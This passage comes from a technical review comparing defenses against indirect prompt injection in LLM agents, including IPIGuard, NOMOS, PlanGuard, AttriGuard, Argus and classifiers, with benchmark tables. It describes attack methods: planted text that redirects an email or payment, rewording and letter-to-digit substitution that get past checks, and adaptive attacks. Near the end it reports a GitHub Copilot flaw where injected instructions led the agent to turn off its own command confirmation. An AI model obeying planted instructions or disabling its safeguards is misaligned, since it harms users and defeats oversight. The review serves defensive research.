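Ma and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard that ignores any rule looser than the default. The attack success rate fell to zero with every router, but the agent completed only 9 to 11 tasks with the cheaper ones. A developer who has to use a weak rule writer can use this safeguard to make it fail closed.

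An and colleagues tested a similar division of labor in IPIGuard. They varied the planner, which writes the graph from the clean request, and the executor, which reads the results and fills in the unknown arguments. This time, a stronger planner did not improve security. The attack counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Planner | Executor | Utility under attack | Successful attacks (of 629) | Cost of all tasks |
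|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 33.6% | 1 | $0.49 |
| o4-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 23 | $3.18 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3% | 25 | $13.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 53.1% | 8 | $43.56 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 69.5% | 11 | $56.11 |

Stronger planners helped the 7B executor complete more tasks, but successful attacks also rose from 1 to more than 20. This is probably because a more complete plan contains more payments and messages with unknown arguments, which the small executor fills in from text that an attacker may have written. The arguments therefore need to be checked even when a strong model writes the plan. ROPE's rules restrict where these values can come from, but IPIGuard's graph does not.

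In IPIGuard, a 7B planner with GPT-4o as executor completed more tasks and let through fewer attacks than a GPT-4o planner with a 7B executor. It also cost more than three times as much, because planning takes only about a fifth of the tokens and GPT-4o handled the rest. The result may not carry over to the choice between planning and reading in CaMeL, because IPIGuard's executor has more power than CaMeL's reader. The executor chooses the arguments of real actions, and no policy can stop it.

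Some attacks succeed however good the rule writer is. Yu and colleagues found that all 16 attacks that got past Progent in their Banking test involved requests that did not name the account to pay, such as a request to pay a bill "like last month". No model can derive the right account number from those words, so Progent's rules could not exclude the attacker's account.

Their alternative, NOMOS, takes its rules from an organization's written policy, not from each request. A rule such as "pay only accounts that the user has named or paid before" applies however the user phrases the task. In the Banking test, NOMOS stopped all 288 attempts to reach the attacker's goal, although in 8 runs the agent diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before. It also blocked payment of one legitimate bill because the payee's account appeared only in the bill. The researchers wrote the banking policy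 themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

NOMOS also uses a model to turn the policy into rules, and the raw results were often unusable. An instruction to identify the customer before any action became a rule that blocked the tools for identifying customers. Code that compares each rule with the tool descriptions repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Of its 91 candidate rules, 6 referred to an argument that the tool does not have. After the code check, the 26B model's airline rules did not lead to significantly fewer completed tasks than rules from a frontier model or rules written by hand, but the test was too small to show that they were equally good. The rules are produced once, before any user makes a request, so a company could afford a stronger model or a human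 reviewer for this step even if a small model runs the assistant every day.

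## Checks on each action before it runs

Orchestrator-8B and the supplier assistant read search results before choosing their next call, so text planted in those results reaches the model that plans. A developer who wants to keep this design can add a *verification layer*, in which code or another model checks each proposed action before it runs. Planted text may still mislead the orchestrator, but the harmful call runs only if the check also fails.

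### Fixed rules at the tool

The simplest check is code that inspects each call before the tool runs it. The supplier assistant's mail tool could refuse every recipient outside the company, which would stop it from sending the contract to an outsider even if the orchestrator had been misled. A rule like this needs no model and very little compute. It doesn't take the supplier's page as input, so no wording on the page can change which recipients it allows. CapLite's final check, which compares recipients and amounts with the user's request, is a strict version of the same idea. However, someone has to know in advance which calls are legitimate. If the manager later wanted the assistant to write to the suppliers, the rule would need exceptions, and an attacker could try to exploit them.

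Rules also need something definite to check, such as the recipient field in a mail tool, but an agent with a command line can do almost anything through one tool. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the ideas of Progent and CaMeL to their terminal agent. In both versions, code compared each command with permissions derived from the user's request. They tested five models on up to 200 attacked tasks each, and neither version measurably reduced the share of compromised runs. With GPT-4o-mini, the share fell from 46.5% to 43.0% under both. The Progent version also reduced the share of user tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 54.0% to 17.0%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it raised the share of compromised runs from 6.5% to 27.1%.

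The scoring may explain part of this result, because the model that judged the runs may have counted attempts that the rules then blocked. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the two versions they tested, both of which were simplified.

### Comparison with a clean plan

PlanGuard derives its rules afresh for each request. An isolated planner, which sees only the request and the tool descriptions, lists the calls it expects. For the supplier task, the list might contain three searches and one e-mail to Maria. Code then compares each call the agent proposes with this list:

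- A call that matches an entry exactly goes through.
- The code blocks a call to any tool that is not on the list.
- A call to a listed tool with different arguments goes to a second model, which judges whether the difference is harmless.

*PlanGuard* reports a test on the InjecAgent benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role. To make the test harder, the researchers told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool result. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. The first two rules alone also stopped every attack, but they raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The second model reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

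The test therefore shows that the second model prevents false alarms, but it gives little evidence about whether that model can stop an attack. Most InjecAgent attacks need a tool unrelated to the user's task, so code can catch them. The theft in the supplier example uses the mail tool, which is on the list, so the second model would have to decide whether to allow the call. It receives the agent's stated reasoning along with the call, and that reasoning may repeat the attacker's excuse for sending the contract.

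PlanGuard adds one model call per request to produce the plan, and another for each action that doesn't match it. The paper gives no time or cost figures, but suggests that specially trained small models could later do both jobs more cheaply.

### Re-running the step with altered text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether the retrieved content caused the call. In the supplier example, their method would work as follows:

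1. The orchestrator reads the supplier's page and proposes to send the contract to the outside address.
2. A helper model rewrites the page so that it describes things instead of ordering them. "You should send the report", for instance, becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The same orchestrator chooses its next call again. It sees the same earlier calls as before, but with the rewritten results.
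4. Code compares the two choices. If the e-mail does not reappear, the code blocks it and returns a warning. If it reappears unchanged, it runs. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, the helper model decides, seeing only the user's request and the competing versions of the call.

In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, He and colleagues gave the orchestrator the rewritten page from the start. Benign utility was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% for the full method, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs.

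The main tests of AttriGuard used four models and 882 attacked AgentDojo tasks. Without a defense, attacks succeeded an average of 16.9% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% with Llama-3.3-70B, across four kinds of attack. AttriGuard reduced both rates to zero. Benign utility rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.3% with Llama.

He and colleagues left models below 10 billion parameters out of the main tests because they generally cannot do such tasks, but tried Llama-3-8B on the Banking and Slack suites. AttriGuard cut the success rates of two kinds of attack from 10.9% and 17.1% to zero. Benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when not under attack, fell only from 35.3% to 32.4%. This is encouraging for weak orchestrators, although an agent that fails about two thirds of its tasks would be of little use with or without the check.

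Running each step twice raised the average task time from 11 seconds to 32 with Gemini, and from 14 to 41 with Llama. In the same comparison, CaMeL took 165 seconds with Gemini and 105 with Llama.

The method also assumes that an orchestrator makes the same choice twice when there is no attack. Llama-3.3-70B lost about 20 points of benign utility in the Travel suite, where a task can need 18 calls. He and colleagues attribute the loss to the model choosing differently on the second run. A small orchestrator may be at least as inconsistent, which would make false alarms more frequent on long tasks.

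AttriGuard cannot help when the user has told the agent to follow instructions in retrieved content, as in "complete the to-do list in this file". The test by He and colleagues excluded such cases, along with attacks that only change the agent's written answer.

### Classifiers and other checks on incoming text

Many products use a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or malicious. It usually screens retrieved content before the orchestrator reads it, while a separate judge may check the agent's behavior. According to VentureBeat, Meta's PromptGuard 2 classifier and AlignmentCheck judge together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

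Nguyen and colleagues compared five defenses on Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All five act on what the orchestrator reads, not on the calls it makes. The table gives the average share of runs that the judge marked compromised.

| Defense | How it works | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructions | Tells the agent to obey only the user's request, with a reminder after every tool result | 14.3% |
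| Labels | Marks where untrusted text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the agent's own model restate each result as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | An 8B classifier that blocks text it considers malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same, with a different 8B classifier | 44.0% |

The added instructions required the fewest resources of any defense and worked best. With them, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, had a compromise rate of 1.4%. GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, but Gemma-3-12B's fell by 16.9. Rewriting made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B slightly easier to attack.

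The averages are high because Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Some defenses covered only seven of the ten tasks for most models, so small differences in the table mean little. Both classifiers came from work on chat safety, and a classifier trained on planted instructions might do better.

### Safeguards added by a provider

In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, added safeguards reduced the success rate of attack attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. With reasoning off, no attempt succeeded against the safeguarded agent. The safeguards helped much less in coding, where they reduced the rate from 7.03% to 2.09%.

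Newer models need the safeguards less. Without them, 3.70% of browser attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5. That rate is far lower than Opus 4.8's without safeguards, but higher than Opus 4.8's with them. VentureBeat does not describe the safeguards or say whether the red-teamers could adapt to them.

The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API do not get those safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Someone who builds an orchestrator that way should assume the 31.5% figure applies, or add checks and measure how well they work.

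### Parsing tool results

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return more than the agent needs. In their method, before reading a result, the model outputs a description of the expected data, its format and its limits. A separate call to the model then extracts only that data. If the expected data were a price and a delivery time, the supplier assistant would receive those two numbers without the planted sentence.

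Some tasks, such as summarizing an e-mail, need the full text. For these, a second step shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call. The next table shows how the two steps together perform on AgentDojo against the attack that succeeded most often in these tests, a message written to look as if it came from the user.

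| Model | Attack success rate, before and after | Benign utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |

The method causes a large loss of useful work, much of it from the second step. With extraction alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of tasks, and an average of about 1% of attacks succeeded across three kinds of attack. Yu and colleagues found that the second step often removed ordinary information that the model had mistaken for a trigger. The method also requires several extra model calls for each tool result.

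Parsing does not detect a false value that has the right format. For example, if a planted sentence gives an attacker's address as Doctor John's, the parser passes the address on.

### Enforcement in the operating system

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) presents Argus, a check that runs below the agent in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Programs can open files or connect to other computers only through the kernel, so Argus can detect these actions whatever model or tool started them.

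Argus first reads the user's request and lists the files and hosts named in it, along with what the agent may do to each. A model drafts the list, and code discards any entry that the user's words do not support. Argus lets routine work inside the project folder go ahead. It pauses riskier actions, such as sending data out or changing files elsewhere, until code finds a permission for them or a second model approves. It also tracks programs that have read passwords or keys and restricts where they can send data. When Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible, and the agent can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

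Kashyap and colleagues ran each attack five times and counted it as successful if any run succeeded. The counts below come from their results for 111 attacks in eight groups. They exclude a ninth group of attacks that tried to switch Argus off, all of which failed. The last column covers 43 harmless tasks.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, Argus | Tasks with a false alarm |
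|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 49 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 31 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 41 | 27.9% |

Utility fell by less than two points on every model, because a blocked action rarely ended the task. Argus was best at stopping attacks that ran unexpected commands or stole credentials. It did much worse against text planted in web pages, files and search results. Between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded on the three weaker models, because reading a file or opening a page looks the same whether the user or an attacker wanted it.

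Instructions and labels, the two defenses that had worked best for Nguyen and colleagues, barely helped here. GPT-5.1 resisted 2.7% of attacks with no defense, 2.7% with labels around tool output, and 3.6% with an instruction to ignore commands in that output. Developers should therefore test these defenses on the model and attacks in question before relying on them.

Argus suits agents that work on a computer's files better than it suits the supplier assistant. Its rules concern which host a program contacts, so they may not distinguish an e-mail to Maria from one to a stranger if both go through the company's mail server. It also follows only one family of processes, so it cannot yet connect actions by agents that run separately. Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to start, but Kashyap and colleagues do not report how long paused actions wait for the second model.

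### Attacks designed for the check

Most of these results come from attacks that weren't written for the defense being tested. He and colleagues also used an automated attacker, adapted from Nasr and colleagues (2025). They told it which defense was in place and which calls that defense blocked, and allowed it 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

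| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor, a model that deletes planted text | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON, which re-runs the agent with the user's request masked | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard, on a stricter setting | 0% | 6.6% |

A perfect score against fixed attacks is a poor predictor of how well a defense handles adaptive ones. MELON and AttriGuard both re-run the agent, and no fixed attack succeeded against either. Under adaptive attacks, MELON failed on most tasks and AttriGuard failed on four. With 500 attempts, MELON's failure rate rose to 90.2%, while AttriGuard's did not change.

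In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the attacker wanted the agent to open a certain website. The attacker reworded the text until it only mentioned the site as a source of further information. Opening the site then looked like part of the user's task, and the call survived the second run. A dishonest supplier could do the same by mentioning a price list on another site.

Attackers can get past checks that look for suspicious text by rewording it, but rules about actions don't have this weakness. Kashyap and colleagues cite a test in which replacing letters with digits got planted instructions past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, while the target model still understood them. An attacker facing a rule has to find a harmful action that the rule permits. That may be why Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack gained nothing against Progent. Argus was also tested against six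 attacks aimed at its permission rules. It stopped all six on Opus 4.7, but on each of the other three models, the number of successful attacks was either the same as without Argus or one higher.

### The checker's strength and what it reads

Suppose 20% of attacks mislead the orchestrator, and a checker misses 10% of the same set of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 2% get through. The correct formula is

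P(harm) = P(orchestrator misled) × P(checker misses the attack, given that the orchestrator is misled).

Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 mislead the orchestrator and the checker misses 100. If the errors are independent, about 20 attacks (2%) succeed against both. If every attack the checker misses also misleads the orchestrator, all 100 (10%) could get through.

Two models that read the same page are unlikely to fail independently, since attacks that beat a strong model in the Gray Swan contest often worked on other models too. Also, an attacker who can test texts against both models will keep only those that get past both.

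One remedy is to keep the page away from the checker. AttriGuard's judge receives the request and the calls, and Argus's second model receives a record of the task, the action and the programs involved. Some of the attacker's words can still reach both models through a file name or the body of an e-mail. Argus therefore cuts each piece of text to 512 bytes and instructs its model to treat any instruction in the record as a sign of an attack.

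But a checker that sees too little cannot judge the details of an action, just as PlanGuard's planner cannot verify the payee of a bill it has not read. A reasonable compromise is to have code label each argument with its source, as in information-flow designs, and pass the labels to the checker. The checker could then detect that the supplier assistant took an address from a supplier's page and not from the company directory, without reading the page.

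There is little evidence that the checker has to be stronger than the orchestrator. Argus used GPT-4.1-mini to check four larger models, but Kashyap et al. did not try a stronger checker. He et al. tested AttriGuard with five helper models on the Slack suite. The attack success rate with each helper was either zero or 1.05%, which is consistent with a difference of one attack in 95. Stronger helpers tended to preserve more useful work, and GPT-4o-mini preserved noticeably less than the better ones. Gemma-3-12B, an open model that a developer could host, performed about as well as the light commercial models.

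More context can hurt a weaker model. When Yu and colleagues gave their parser the whole conversation instead of one tool result, Llama-3.1-70B's benign utility fell from 38.1% to 25.8%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 63.9% to 72.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the results give a reason not to rely on one small model. Human reviewers found 60 compromised runs in a sample, and GPT-4o-mini had missed 24 of them. A majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 95% of them. A live check might have a different error rate, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the models disagreed and the models reviewed finished runs. Some of the gain may also come from the two newer models rather than the vote.

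A strong checker need not be expensive, because it reads only the request and the proposed call, not whole web pages, and only has to examine calls with real effects. For the supplier assistant, that could mean one short query to a large model before the e-mail goes out, while the small model handles the searches on its own.

### False alarms and human confirmation

If one call in 10,000 is harmful and the checker wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms (9,999 × 0.01) for each real attack, even if it catches every attack. At the same 1% rate, an agent that makes eight calls per task, as Orchestrator-8B does, would trigger at least one false alarm in about 8% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁸) if the errors were independent. If only a tenth of the calls can do harm, checking only those would cut the false alarms from about 100 to about 10.

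Blocking a call that raises an alarm may prevent the task from being completed, so He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm the call. But someone who has approved 100 harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next one without much thought. Zhao, Shi and their colleagues simulated the user in their experiments, so their results do not show how often that happens.

A person also has to see the right information. If the orchestrator writes the confirmation message, it may describe the theft as "sending the requested document". Code should instead display the actual recipient and attachment, and where the address came from. This would make the theft of the contract fairly obvious to the manager. It would help less with a supplier's changed bank details, because they look plausible and someone would have to phone the supplier to check them.

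The agent must not be able to turn the confirmation off. Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which planted instructions led the agent to turn off command confirmation by editing a settings file. It then ran the attacker's command without asking. The setting should have been stored where the agent had no permission to change it.
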